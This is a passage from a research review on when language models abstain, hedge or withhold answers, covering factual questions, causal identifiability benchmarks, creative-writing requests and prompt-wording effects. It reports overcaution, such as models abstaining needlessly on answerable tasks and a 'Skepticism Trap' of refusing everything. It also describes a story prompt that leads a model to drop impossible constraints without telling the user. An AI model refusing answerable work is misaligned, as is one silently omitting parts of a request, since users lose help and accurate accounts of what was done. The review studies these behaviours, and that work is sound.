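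Yona and colleagues propose a third option besides answering confidently and abstaining, which is to answer and say that the answer is uncertain. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answers to a group of questions, and 60% of them are correct. If it declines all the questions, the user loses the correct answers. If it answers them all confidently, 40% of its answers are confident errors. If it answers them all but says that it is unsure, the user gets the correct answers along with a warning about the wrong ones.

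The warning is useful only if it reflects the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. If a model hedges every answer, the user can't tell which ones to doubt. Yona and colleagues define this uncertainty as how likely the model is to contradict its answer if asked again. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's words only have to match its internal state, not the outside world. They limit the proposal to factual matters and exclude creative work, where they regard invention as desirable.

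Current models still hedge poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* found that the hedges models produce unprompted barely separate wrong answers from right ones. Even a model that hedged perfectly would sometimes be confident and wrong, and only learning the correct fact would fix that. Hedging also helps only if someone can act on it, for example by checking the answer elsewhere.

AA-Omniscience counts a reply as not attempted only if it contains no answer, so a wrong answer scores the same with or without an honest warning. A model that answered with such warnings, as Yona and colleagues advise, could have a higher hallucination rate than one that declined to answer, even if its users were better informed.

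## How well do models withhold causal conclusions the data do not support?

Unlike most factual questions, a causal question can be unanswerable even with every recorded fact, because the answer depends partly on what would have happened under different conditions. In such cases the correct answer is "cannot be determined from this", however much the model knows.

### Why complete data may not settle a causal question

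Suppose 2,000 people have the same illness and 1,000 of them take a drug. Of those who take it, 600 (60%) recover, compared with 400 (40%) of those who don't. The records are complete and accurate. A health official wants to know how much higher the recovery rate would be if everyone took the drug than if nobody did. Statisticians call this difference the average treatment effect.

The official is asking how the same 2,000 people would do if everyone took the drug and if nobody did. The 20-percentage-point difference doesn't answer that, because it compares the people who took the drug with the people who didn't. We know each person's outcome under only one of the two policies. If everyone had taken the drug, the 600 takers who recovered would still have recovered, but anywhere from none to all of the other 1,000 people might have recovered too. If nobody had taken it, the outcomes of the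 1,000 takers would be unknown in the same way.

| | Recoveries on record | Unknown recoveries | Possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the drug | 600 | 0 to 1,000 | 30% to 80% |
| Nobody takes the drug | 400 | 0 to 1,000 | 20% to 70% |

The lowest possible average effect combines the worst case with the drug and the best case without it, which gives 30% − 70%, or −40 percentage points (−0.4). The highest is 80% − 20%, or +60 points (+0.6). The drug might therefore do great harm or great good. A study of two million people with the same percentages would give the same range.

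The 20-point difference could be misleading because of confounding, which occurs when something affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, take their title from a textbook case. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. In the drug example, age could play the part of the weather:

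| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Young people who recovered | 525 of 750 (70%) | 175 of 250 (70%) |
| Old people who recovered | 75 of 250 (30%) | 225 of 750 (30%) |
| Everyone who recovered | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Here the drug has no effect on recovery. Young people recover more often with or without it, and they are more likely to take it. If the records include age, and nothing else influences both drug use and recovery, an analyst can find the true effect by comparing people of the same age. The effect is then identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. If the records leave out age, the effect is not identifiable. Even with age recorded, the analyst can't prove from the records that it is the only confounder, and has to justify that assumption from outside the data.

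Randomisation supplies the missing assumption. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the two groups differ only by chance. About 60% of the people who didn't take it would then have recovered if they had, and about 40% of the takers would have recovered if they hadn't, so the effect is about 0.2. The recorded numbers are the same as before, but random assignment now justifies comparing the two groups directly.

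*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) grades identification and estimation separately. Identification means finding a research design that would answer the question under stated assumptions. Estimation means carrying out that design on the available data. More data makes an estimate more precise, but it can't make an unidentifiable effect identifiable.

Some research with "causal abstention" in its name does not test whether a model recognises an unsupported causal claim, though its methods may improve abstention on factual questions. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) presents a method called Aspect-Based Causal Abstention and tests it on question-answering and fact-checking datasets. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a group of methods that analyse what causes a model to abstain. Their own method replaces the names in a question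 and its evidence with invented ones, and abstains if the model's answer does not change to match.

### Do models drop their caution when someone asks for advice?

Each of Okumura's six scenarios describes a correlation with several possible explanations. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. In another, companies that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted to cut meetings. Each scenario had an academic version, which asked whether the data showed that AI had caused the change, and a practical version, which asked for management advice about adopting AI. Four models answered each version of each scenario ten times, for a total of 480 replies.

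Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four models under test, scored every reply from 0 to 3:

- 0: The reply treats the correlation as causal.
- 1: It adds only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully".
- 2: It names a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation.
- 3: It explains what would settle the matter, such as a control group.

Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as cautious. These are the shares of cautious replies:

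| Model | Academic | Practical advice | Practical, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura collected new replies to the practical prompts and then asked each model to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships". Before this request, the new replies were about as cautious as the first set.

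The models could still name confounders, since they did so in nearly every academic reply. The experiment can't establish whether requests for advice raised their threshold for doing so, because the two versions of the prompts differed in more than their setting.

In the main text, Okumura describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical, but five of the six practical prompts in the appendix leave out the data. In one, the user says only that a company would like to adopt AI agents to become more efficient, and asks where to start. Each trial ran in a fresh session, so with these prompts the model saw no figures and had no correlation to misinterpret. A careful adviser might still have asked whether AI agents would make the company more efficient, but a model that didn't ask was accepting the user's assumption, not drawing a causal conclusion from weak data.

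The sixth practical prompt did include the data, and it asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The two Claude models and GPT-5.5 were cautious in all 30 replies to it, and Gemini in 4 of 10. Across the other five prompts, only 1 of 200 replies was cautious. We can't tell from one scenario whether the data or the open-ended question made the replies more cautious, but the result suggests that a business setting alone does not remove a model's caution.

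All six scenarios also called for caution, so the experiment could not measure false abstention. A model that doubted every causal claim, including the conclusions of well-run randomised trials, would have looked perfect. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the models recovered after the follow-up request by checking the evidence or by producing a standard list of caveats.

Another difficulty is that the scoring rule gives credit for mentioning a problem even if the model doesn't withhold the conclusion. A reply could recommend adopting AI throughout the company and still score 2 by adding that other factors may explain the reported gains.

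Okumura's results are good evidence that these models seldom volunteer causal caveats when someone asks for help with a plan. That matters to a manager who doesn't think to ask about confounders. The results are much weaker evidence of whether the models can tell supported causal claims from unsupported ones, or of where they set their threshold.

### Which benchmarks reward withholding?

Many causal benchmarks contain no questions on which a model should withhold a conclusion. For example, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) points out that every question in CLadder, a widely used collection of about 10,000 causal problems, is identifiable by design, meaning that the information given is enough to determine the answer.

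Du and colleagues built CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that tests whether models make common statistical mistakes. It has 15 challenges, each with five datasets and five versions of a question. For some challenges, the easiest version names the confounder, and the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Ten models answered the questions directly from the raw data and also by writing code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the replies against a rubric. The best model, o4-mini, scored 41% on average when answering directly and 43% with code. Its direct score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest, so it relied heavily on being told what to look for.

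Most of these challenges have a definite answer, so a low score usually reflects poor analysis. The clearest exception is a challenge about uncertainty in causal structure. Its data come from a chain in which X1 affects X2, and X2 affects X3. Observational data alone can't distinguish this chain from one running in the opposite direction, or from a structure in which X2 affects both X1 and X3. In all three, X1 and X3 are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of X2. To earn full marks, a model has to list all three structures and decline to choose between them.

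The ten models averaged 18% on this challenge when answering directly and 16% with code. The best, o4-mini, scored 33% and 32%. The rubric also gives marks for running the right statistical tests, so these figures are not abstention rates. A model that correctly declined to choose could still lose marks for skipping a test. The grading is also imprecise, since in the category that includes this challenge, the scores GPT-4o assigned differed from those of human graders by an average of 15% of the maximum score. Another challenge, about applying results from one population to another, gives some credit for requesting missing information, but withholding an answer is only a small part of it.

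Two newer benchmarks focus on whether models withhold unsupported conclusions. *CausalT5k* (2026) mixes valid and invalid causal claims. When a claim is ambiguous, a model gets credit only if it identifies the specific problem, specifies what information would resolve it, and declines to endorse the claim until it has that information. A reply that only calls for more research gets no credit. A reply that identifies a confounder but still concludes that the claim is probably true also fails, although Okumura's scoring rule could count it as cautious.

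*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) introduces CausalT3, which also includes questions that the evidence can't settle. The paper describes a "Skepticism Trap", in which a model appears safe only because it refuses everything. Its definition of a good response includes conditional answers. In the drug example, a model could say that the effect is 0.2 if a coin toss decided who took the drug, and that otherwise the data don't determine the effect.

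### Can current models tell which effects are identifiable?

In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues generate a causal structure, a story that describes it and, for many tasks, a table of data. A mathematical procedure determines whether an effect is identifiable from a given structure, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's judgement. The models work as agents that can run code. Where an effect may be unidentifiable, the answer format lets them abstain, for example by leaving the value empty or choosing a "not identifiable" label. Twelve recent models took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200 tasks, three times each.

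The researchers report abstention errors as shares of a total that includes each model's mistaken abstentions. Converting these figures gives the following approximate results for five of the models. Recall is the share of unidentifiable tasks on which the model abstained.

| Model | Recall, realistic exam (16 tasks) | Recall, hard exam (56 tasks) | False abstentions per run, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
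| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 100% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 87% | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57% | 80% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 85% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50% | 90% | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra abstained almost exactly when it should have on CausalDS, but it had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. A model should abstain on AA-Omniscience when it doesn't know the answer, and on CausalDS when nobody could answer from the information given.

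GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had about the same recall on the hard exam, but GPT-5.5 also abstained on about 11 tasks per run that it should have answered, while Fable 5.1 did so on fewer than one. Assuming all 144 identifiable tasks allowed abstention, d′ was about 2.6 for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 figure is especially uncertain because the model made only two false abstentions in three runs.

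A model that answered causal questions well did not necessarily abstain when it should have. On the realistic exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 98% of the identifiable questions with discrete answers right, not counting any on which it abstained, but it abstained on only half of the unidentifiable tasks. Every model could reconstruct the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly when that was the task, but the models had more trouble working out whether that structure made the effect identifiable.

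Both this study and Okumura's tested GPT-5.5. In Okumura's study, it named specific alternative explanations in all 60 of its academic replies, but in the realistic exam it failed to abstain on nearly a quarter of the unidentifiable tasks. A model can therefore readily list possible confounders when asked about causation and still misjudge whether an effect is identifiable.

Four of the five models had much lower recall on the realistic exam than on the hard one. A likely reason is that the realistic exam relies heavily on instruments. An instrument is something that changes who gets a treatment but affects the outcome only through that treatment. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, which increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but the data don't include it. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation.

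Under suitable assumptions, comparing farms with high and low subsidies can reveal how irrigation affects erosion on farms where the subsidy changed the decision to irrigate. Finding the average effect across all farms requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation causes the same amount of erosion everywhere. Economists sometimes make that assumption, but CausalDS does not, so it labels the average effect unidentifiable. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because of an instrument such as the subsidy.

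Scenes built around a simple instrument account for at most 14 of the 16 unidentifiable tasks in the realistic exam and at most 22 of the 56 in the hard exam. Some of the hard exam's more complex scenes may also contain instruments, so the difference could be smaller than it appears. Some of the models' apparent failures to abstain may come from an assumption that many human analysts would accept. A fairer test would state which assumptions the model may make, or give credit for an answer that names the assumption it depends on.

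Safety refusals may also explain Claude Fable 5.1's low recall on the realistic exam. The provider's safety system refused some of the tasks, and CausalDS counts an invalid answer to an unidentifiable task as a failure to abstain, so a refusal could lower the model's abstention score even though the model made no causal claim. For the hard exam, the researchers removed scenes that had triggered a refusal from Fable 5.1 in a trial run.

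The grading also penalises some informative answers. When a task asks for a 95% interval for an unidentifiable effect, CausalDS marks only an empty answer correct. In the drug example, the data support exactly the range from −0.4 to +0.6, but a model that gave this range would fail, as would one that confidently reported an effect of 0.2.

Some models' decisions to abstain also changed from one attempt to the next. Leban and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 a smaller exam ten times each. On the questions with discrete answers, which included those that called for abstention, Astra's results barely changed. GLM and Qwen passed many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single run overstated their reliability.

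## What counts as abstention in creative writing?

If a user asks for a poem about a lighthouse keeper and the model replies "I don't know", the model has failed. The user wanted it to invent the keeper, so it had no facts to get wrong.

Some creative requests require something a model can't supply, such as a wedding toast that must include a true story the user hasn't provided. No published study appears to measure how often models abstain, rightly or wrongly, when people ask for fiction or poetry. The available evidence comes from instruction-following tests that include some stories, long factual texts, and measurements of how much a model's replies vary.

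### When should a model withhold something?

Abstaining makes sense in at least four situations. Abstention is false only when the model should have fulfilled the request, so the last column uses a different request from the rest of each row.

| Situation | Request | Good response | Missed abstention | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | A ten-line poem in four stanzas of three lines each | Points out that this makes twelve lines and asks which instruction to drop | Writes twelve lines without comment | Declines to write a story with a dead narrator, because the dead can't speak |
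| Facts only the user has | A poem about my grandfather's years at sea, for his 90th birthday | Asks about his ships and voyages, or leaves marked gaps | Invents a ship and a storm | Demands the name of the ship before writing about an imaginary sailor |
| Claims about real people | A story about Marie Curie that ends with something she really said about failure | Writes the story but explains that it can't vouch for a quotation | Makes up a line and presents it as hers | Declines to write a scene in which Curie argues with a ghost, because no record of it exists |
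| Beyond the model's ability | A 300-word story that reads the same backwards, letter by letter | Offers a short palindrome and says that it can't manage 300 words | Delivers a text that isn't a palindrome and calls it one | Declines to write a sonnet, though it can, because the result may not be very good |

Every model should ask the user about the ten-line poem and the grandfather's voyages. The right response to the Curie and palindrome requests depends on the model, because some models may know a genuine quotation or be able to write the palindrome, and others may not.

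*SEIF* (2026), which presents a method for training models to follow instructions, labels a request contradictory only if no possible text could satisfy it, so a request that is merely difficult, such as one with a tight word limit, doesn't count. The rule is sensible, but one of the paper's examples of a contradiction is a text with one sentence and three paragraphs, which an experimental novelist could easily write by continuing the sentence across the paragraph breaks. Anyone testing creative writing would have to check that a supposedly impossible form is impossible.

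*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written specifications of their behaviour, reproduces a rule that, for real people, "creativity should not come at the expense of truthfulness". Taken literally, this would forbid writing about Curie's ghost. The rule works only if it is limited to details that a reader will take as fact, such as a quotation the user wants to be genuine.

Clarifying questions are harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its judge model to count pointing out a problem with the question as abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses very similar instructions but also counts a request for clarification. But a writing assistant may ask questions for other reasons. A prompt in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) tells the model that a good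 question should be creative and spark the user's thoughts. For example, a model asked for a poem about a lighthouse keeper might ask whether the keeper has a secret. This helps the user come up with ideas, but the model could have written the poem without an answer. A question should count as abstention only if the model withholds some or all of the writing until the user replies.

Some writing assistants ask questions before writing because their developers tell them to. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to ask about the facts, names and tone the user wants, since only the user knows them. A model given this prompt would probably ask the right questions about the grandfather, but its questions wouldn't show whether it would have noticed the need to ask without the prompt.

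It is also unclear which requests count as creative. The definition in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) includes poems and literary memoirs but excludes speeches for real occasions, such as eulogies. It would therefore cover the poem for the grandfather but not a birthday speech about the same voyages, although both need the same missing facts. An evaluator who used this definition would leave out the wedding toast and many other requests where the model should clearly ask the user for facts.

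### Do models point out contradictions?

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test, using contradictory instructions. It takes 100 detailed requests for six kinds of task, including stories, emails and reviews, and adds demands that contradict the existing ones, such as asking for at least ten sentences in an email that must have exactly five.

When asked whether a request contained a contradiction, the best models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 87.3%. (F1 combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.) When asked to carry out the requests, models seldom mentioned the problem. With one or two contradictions in the request, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only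 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution itself and saying so in 9%.

Gu and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing and abstaining on under-specified problems. Part of the gap here may have another cause, since the model may have noticed some contradictions only because it was asked about them.

The researchers also tried instructing four models to check for contradictions and ask about any they found. These are the shares of requests on which each model then asked for clarification, with d′ calculated from the two rates:

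| Model | Contradictory requests | Consistent requests | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 40% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 53% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 28% | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, none of the four models asked for clarification on more than 7% of the contradictory requests, and none asked needlessly. So the models could tell the two kinds of request apart fairly well, but the instruction made them so much more willing to ask that GPT-4o asked for clarification on 40 of 100 requests that had nothing wrong with them.

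These results pool stories with emails, plans and reviews, so they can't show whether models behave differently on fiction. The models are also old by current standards.

Other tests of instruction following can't reveal this behaviour because their designers remove impossible requests. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) rejects incompatible combinations of instructions before testing, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) treats unachievable combinations in an older benchmark as faults and revises them. A story-writing prompt in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) tells the model to satisfy as many constraints as possible, to put natural flow ahead of satisfying every one, and not to mention the constraints in the text. A model that followed this prompt would drop an impossible demand without telling the user.

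### Can a model withhold only the doubtful parts?

In another form of partial abstention, the model writes the parts of a piece it can support and leaves out the rest. In the grandfather's poem, it could describe the sea and the homecoming and leave a gap for the name of the ship.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, present a method called selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful detail with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. It has four steps:

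1. The model writes a full reply.
2. It splits the reply into single claims and rates its confidence in each.
3. For every claim below a chosen level of confidence, it writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that reaches the level. If none does, it drops the claim.
4. It joins the remaining claims into a readable text.

To measure how much detail survives, the researchers count how many people each claim could describe:

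information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) ÷ log(all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information, and "born in England" scores 0.28. A model that replaces "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim would keep none.

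The researchers tested five models on biographies and on questions about various other subjects. Selective abstraction gave fewer errors than deleting doubtful claims for the same amount of information, reducing the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. In 100 comparisons, AI judges preferred the vaguer reply 58 times and the original 21 times. For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 comparisons and the vaguer reply in 3, often because the vaguer reply had lost detail without becoming more accurate.

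Goren and colleagues also give examples from forecasts, moral questions, personal advice and an imagined change in gravity, but none from stories or poems. The gravity example suggests why fiction would be difficult. The model's original reply about a world with half the gravity described buildings with slimmer columns and longer spans. When the method required 90% confidence, the reply contained only the claim that buildings "would be designed with structural elements", which is safer but doesn't help someone trying to picture that world.

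Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, train models to give only the parts of an answer they can reliably produce. They have a model write an answer and split it into fragments, and a larger model checks the fragments against a reference, such as a person's Wikipedia article. In a biography, where most facts are independent, they delete the wrong ones. In a mathematical solution, where each step depends on earlier steps, they replace everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". They then train the model on the edited answers.

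*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* tests its method on biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine. Tuning one 70-billion-parameter model for maximum correctness made 87% of the fragments it gave correct, compared with 51% after ordinary training. But its answers were only 25% complete on average, about half as complete as after ordinary training. If a full answer needs 20 correct fragments, this model would typically supply five.

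Both methods were designed for factual or reasoning text, so they apply to creative writing only by analogy. The HALT paper describes answering every prompt as desirable for tasks such as writing poems. Neither method distinguishes a doubtful fact from a harmless invention, and almost every claim in a story about an imaginary sailor is untrue. HALT also treats fragments as either independent or links in a chain, but deleting one line of a poem can spoil a rhyme several lines away. A poem has no reference text to check fragments against, which hinders both training and testing.

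The analogy works best for details that are supposed to be true. A model that doesn't know the name of the grandfather's ship could write "the ships you sailed on", which is vaguer but accurate, and the poem would still read well.

### Can variation between drafts reveal missing information?

In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) study the range of replies a model might give to a prompt, which they call the generation space. For example, "Write an email to Dan" should have a smaller space than "Write an email". They built 9,300 pairs of prompts like this, including some for poems and stories, and looked for a measurement that would identify which prompt in each pair had the larger space.

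EigenScore was the most successful. It takes ten replies to the same prompt, represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and calculates how widely they spread. The best version for each of five small models ranked between 60% and 75% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

The researchers then used 1,740 prompts that another team had labelled as ambiguous or clear. One version of EigenScore was higher on average for the ambiguous prompts in all five models. The difference was statistically significant but small. If the two groups were about the same size, the reported statistics imply an AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.59, so the score would be little help in deciding whether to ask for clarification of a particular prompt. Among the ambiguous prompts, the score was also higher for those where a model asked a clarifying question at least once in ten attempts.

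In creative writing, a prompt such as "Write a poem" has an enormous generation space but needs no clarification, so a high score may only mean that many different poems would be acceptable. A low score doesn't show that a model knows the answer. Yu and colleagues point out that their measure ignores content, so a model that invented the same name for a ship every time would look as certain as one that knew the real name.

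*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) helps with the first of these problems by offering a framework in which the value of variation depends on the purpose of the task. Variation is a merit when the purpose is creative exploration or fair representation of different groups, and a fault when it is factual accuracy or safety. One request can have several of these purposes.

Dhingra's framework fits the grandfather's poem well, although Dhingra reports no experiments and discusses abstention only for factual questions. The drafts should differ in imagery but keep the same name for the ship. An evaluator could ask for ten drafts and compare only the details that the user expects to be true. If the ship is the *Margaret* in one draft and the *Orion* in another, the model is making up the name.

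### Is it the same ability under another name?

One view is that abstention in creative writing is ordinary abstention, with the same steps of detecting, deciding and expressing as when a model faces an unanswerable question. The results from He and colleagues fit this view, because models failed to mention problems that they could detect, as they do on other tasks.

The opposing view is that creative abstention is a different ability. The invented meeting in a Lisbon bookshop is a fabrication in a wedding toast but would be fine in a short story, because people expect the details of a toast to be true. The model knows equally little about the couple in both cases. A model could therefore recognise gaps in its knowledge very well and still misjudge which details the user wants to be real.

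Uncertainty also has a different role in fiction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models passages from stories by skilled writers and compared how surprising the writer's next sentence and the model's own were to that model. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. A model's own writing is naturally predictable to it, but the gap remained in measures designed to correct for this. The gap was wider in creative writing than in other kinds of text, and more surprising writing tended to score higher for quality. Withholding whatever is improbable might be sensible for facts, but a model that did so in fiction would discard many of the best lines. However, a sentence can be improbable even when there is no doubt that the model can meet the request, so these results don't rule out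 a shared ability to abstain that relies on some other signal.

Making a model more cautious about facts does not necessarily make its stories less varied. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied two methods for reducing factual errors to story writing. Having the model question and revise its own draft increased the variety of wording by about 2–8%, while adjusting its choice of words using its earlier layers reduced the variety by about the same amount. Neither method makes a model abstain, and pushing a model to abstain may do more damage. When Lim and colleagues steered models with a pattern derived from question answering, the models also withheld ordinary replies to casual greetings.

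Paired requests could help show whether abstention in creative writing and on factual questions depends on the same ability. An evaluator could ask for the same scene once as fiction and once as a true account. Only the true account would call for abstention, provided that human raters agree on which details must be real. If models with a high d′ on these pairs also had a high d′ on factual questions, after controlling for general capability, that would suggest a shared ability. If success on the pairs instead correlated with skill at inferring what users want, that would suggest creative abstention is a separate ability.

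The answer may also differ between the four situations. A made-up quotation from Marie Curie is a factual error inside a story, and the ten-line poem is an arithmetic problem, so a model that abstains well on other tasks has a good chance of handling both. Handling the request for the grandfather's poem depends more on understanding why the user wants it.

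## How much of the difference comes from the way the question is asked?

The tests of factual, causal and creative tasks also differ in how they present the option to abstain. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. CausalDS offers a "not identifiable" label for many of its questions. The contradictory writing requests from He and colleagues don't mention declining unless the researchers add an instruction. If a model abstains more on one of these tests than on another, the cause could be the task or the prompt.

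A prompt effect is a change in abstention when an evaluator asks the same questions differently. A task effect is a difference in abstention between two kinds of question when the prompt wording, the answer format and any mention of abstaining are the same. Comparing scores from separate benchmarks mixes the two effects.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model abstains. The prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used included the phrase "it's better to be safe than sorry". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35% when the cautionary language was removed from the prompt.

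Prompts can also give a model different grounds for abstaining. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses two instructions for multiple-choice questions, one to abstain if unsure and the other to abstain if none of the choices is correct. If a model is certain that one of the four choices is correct but unsure which, it should abstain under the first instruction and guess under the second.

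### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

An evaluator could try to standardise abstention by telling the model how its replies will be scored. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t, a stated threshold, for an abstention. A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than t.

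The main test used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates:

| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

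At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

A rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase. But four other open models abstained on only 38–66% of the questions with the line included, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

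The line both gives the model an explicit option to abstain and restricts the format of its reply. The option to abstain probably matters more. At a threshold of 0.75, asking the model to keep its replies to a few words lowered abstention to 9%. Telling it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, with no scoring rule, produced 55% abstention. Two paraphrases of the same scoring rule produced 35% and 10%.

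A model whose abstention rate stays flat may still be following the rule. It would abstain at all three thresholds if it thought it had less than a 50% chance of being right on nearly every question. But that would have been too pessimistic here. When the researcher, rather than the models, applied the 0.5 threshold, using confidence scores corrected against known answers, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

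Inconsistent decisions are better evidence against rule-following. A model that follows the rule might answer a question at a threshold of 0.5 and decline it at 0.9, but it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the final version of OLMo 3 did this on 40% of the questions, and the average for the 12 versions was 13.5%. Stating a threshold might have changed how confident the models were, in which case some of these reversals would be consistent with the rule.

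In another test, the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The 12 versions still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more in this test, but the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers.

A high abstention rate under a scoring rule is poor evidence that a model is following the rule. Even after the researcher trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated threshold, its abstention still depended on how the prompt was worded. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of the questions, but it answered about 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

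These models have 3 to 32 billion parameters, and leading models may follow such rules better. The paper cites earlier results in which four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on everything.

### Does an "Unknown" option make models give up?

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave facts that settled whether a conclusion was true or false. When the models had to choose "True" or "False", they got 79% right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

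Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects had much less effect. No model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

The prompts differed as well as the tasks, so the apparent task effect may partly reflect the wording. For the logic problems, the researchers also changed the instruction, from asking whether the conclusion was true or false to asking whether it was true, false or undetermined. For the four-option questions, they only added a fifth option and kept the same instruction. The logic prompt therefore gave the model a stronger hint that some problems had no answer.

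In another experiment, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. They conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. But the instruction still contained the same wording about undetermined conclusions, so a model could reasonably infer that the odd word stood for those. In one reply, a model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

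To find out whether the models could solve the problems they had declined, the researchers asked again without the "Unknown" option. The models got 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of these problems and guesses on the rest:

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined. The estimate may be too high, because the models got a second attempt, and the follow-up prompt included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the problem could be solved by reasoning.

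The fall in accuracy also doesn't show how well the models chose which problems to decline. With "Unknown" available, they answered 65.5% of the problems and got about 91% of those right, up from 79% when they had to answer everything. On other problems, whose conclusions were undetermined, they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. Together with the false abstention rate of 34.5%, this gives a threshold, c, of about −0.3 and a d′ of about 1.4, so the models were too ready to abstain but could still distinguish the two kinds of problem.

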